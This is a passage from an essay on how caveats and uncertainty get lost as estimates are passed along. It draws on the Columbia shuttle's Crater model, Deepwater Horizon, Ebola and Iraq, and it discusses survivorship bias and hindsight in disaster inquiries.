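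The engineers had reasons to doubt this. In earlier tests with small pieces of debris, Crater had tended to predict too much damage, and it did not account for the tiles' tougher bottom layer. But the piece of foam was about 400 times larger than anything in those tests, by the accident investigation board's best estimate, and nobody knew whether Crater would still overestimate damage at that size.

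On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis. A manager summarised it for the team in charge of the mission, saying that the foam had probably damaged some tiles but did not endanger the shuttle. The team heard little about the uncertainty over Crater. Some engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which could have replaced the argument about Crater with evidence, but managers did not pursue the request. On 1 February Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

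Hot gas entered through a hole in the front edge of the wing, which is made of hard carbon panels instead of tiles, and Crater had not predicted this. The program would have been useful as a warning that prompted someone to look for damage. An engineer who replaced its output with "probably not serious" was relying on experience with small debris, and Crater was also based on small debris.

The accident complicates any advice to be more sceptical of machines. Suppose an officer knows that a planning tool usually overestimates fuel needs, and so cuts its forecasts by a fifth. The officer will be right on most days, but when the brigade enters mountains that the tool's data do not cover, the reduced figure is as unreliable as the original forecast.

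### What the cases have in common, and what they can prove

In each case, people further along received a figure or conclusion without something they needed in order to judge it.

| Case | First figure or judgement | What later readers or listeners often did not get | Compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | 5,000 barrels a day | The range of speeds and the missing second leak | About a tenth of the true flow |
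| Ebola | Up to 1.4 million cases | The condition that nothing would change | Far too high, but the condition did not hold |
| Iraq | Up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents | How little direct evidence there was | No stockpile found |
| Columbia | A gouge deeper than the tiles | How far the foam lay outside the program's tests | Managers thought the shuttle was safe |

Information about uncertainty was lost at different stages. The NOAA scientist and the CDC modellers stated their caveats, but others passed on the numbers without them. The Iraq estimate's writers left out much of the uncertainty themselves. Something similar happens in controlled experiments where people pass answers along a chain, but those experiments don't include careers, secrecy or public pressure.

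Officials kept to the estimate of 5,000 barrels for too long, but the shuttle's managers dismissed an alarming estimate too readily, so the cases don't support a general rule to trust first estimates less.

The greater difficulty is that governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the records come mostly from operations that failed. Suppose briefers leave out the caveats in 900 of 1,000 operations and include them in the other 100, and 2 per cent of each group fail. Investigators will then study 20 failures and find missing caveats in 18. The omission will appear to have caused 90 per cent of the failures, although it made no difference. To find out whether leaving out caveats matters, investigators need the failure rate for each group, which requires records of the operations that succeeded as well.

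The same applies to discounted warnings. Engineers may have been right to set aside many alarming results from Crater and similar programs, but boards don't investigate shuttle flights that end safely. The Ebola projection is a partial exception. It became controversial because the feared disaster did not happen, but it is still a famous case and so unlikely to be typical.

Hindsight is a further problem, because a caveat looks more important once people know that it was justified. The Senate committee's staff tried to guard against this by setting aside post-war discoveries until they had analysed the pre-war material. The committee also acknowledged that an analyst can work meticulously and still be completely wrong. Self-interest may also shape what witnesses remember. For example, responders who insisted that the low flow estimate had not affected their work were also defending that work.

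Inquiries are therefore better at showing how an error can spread than how often it does. They can also miss cases where someone stops it. A commission was already investigating the spill, which is largely why the public knows how the scientists in Houston changed their minds overnight about reopening the well.
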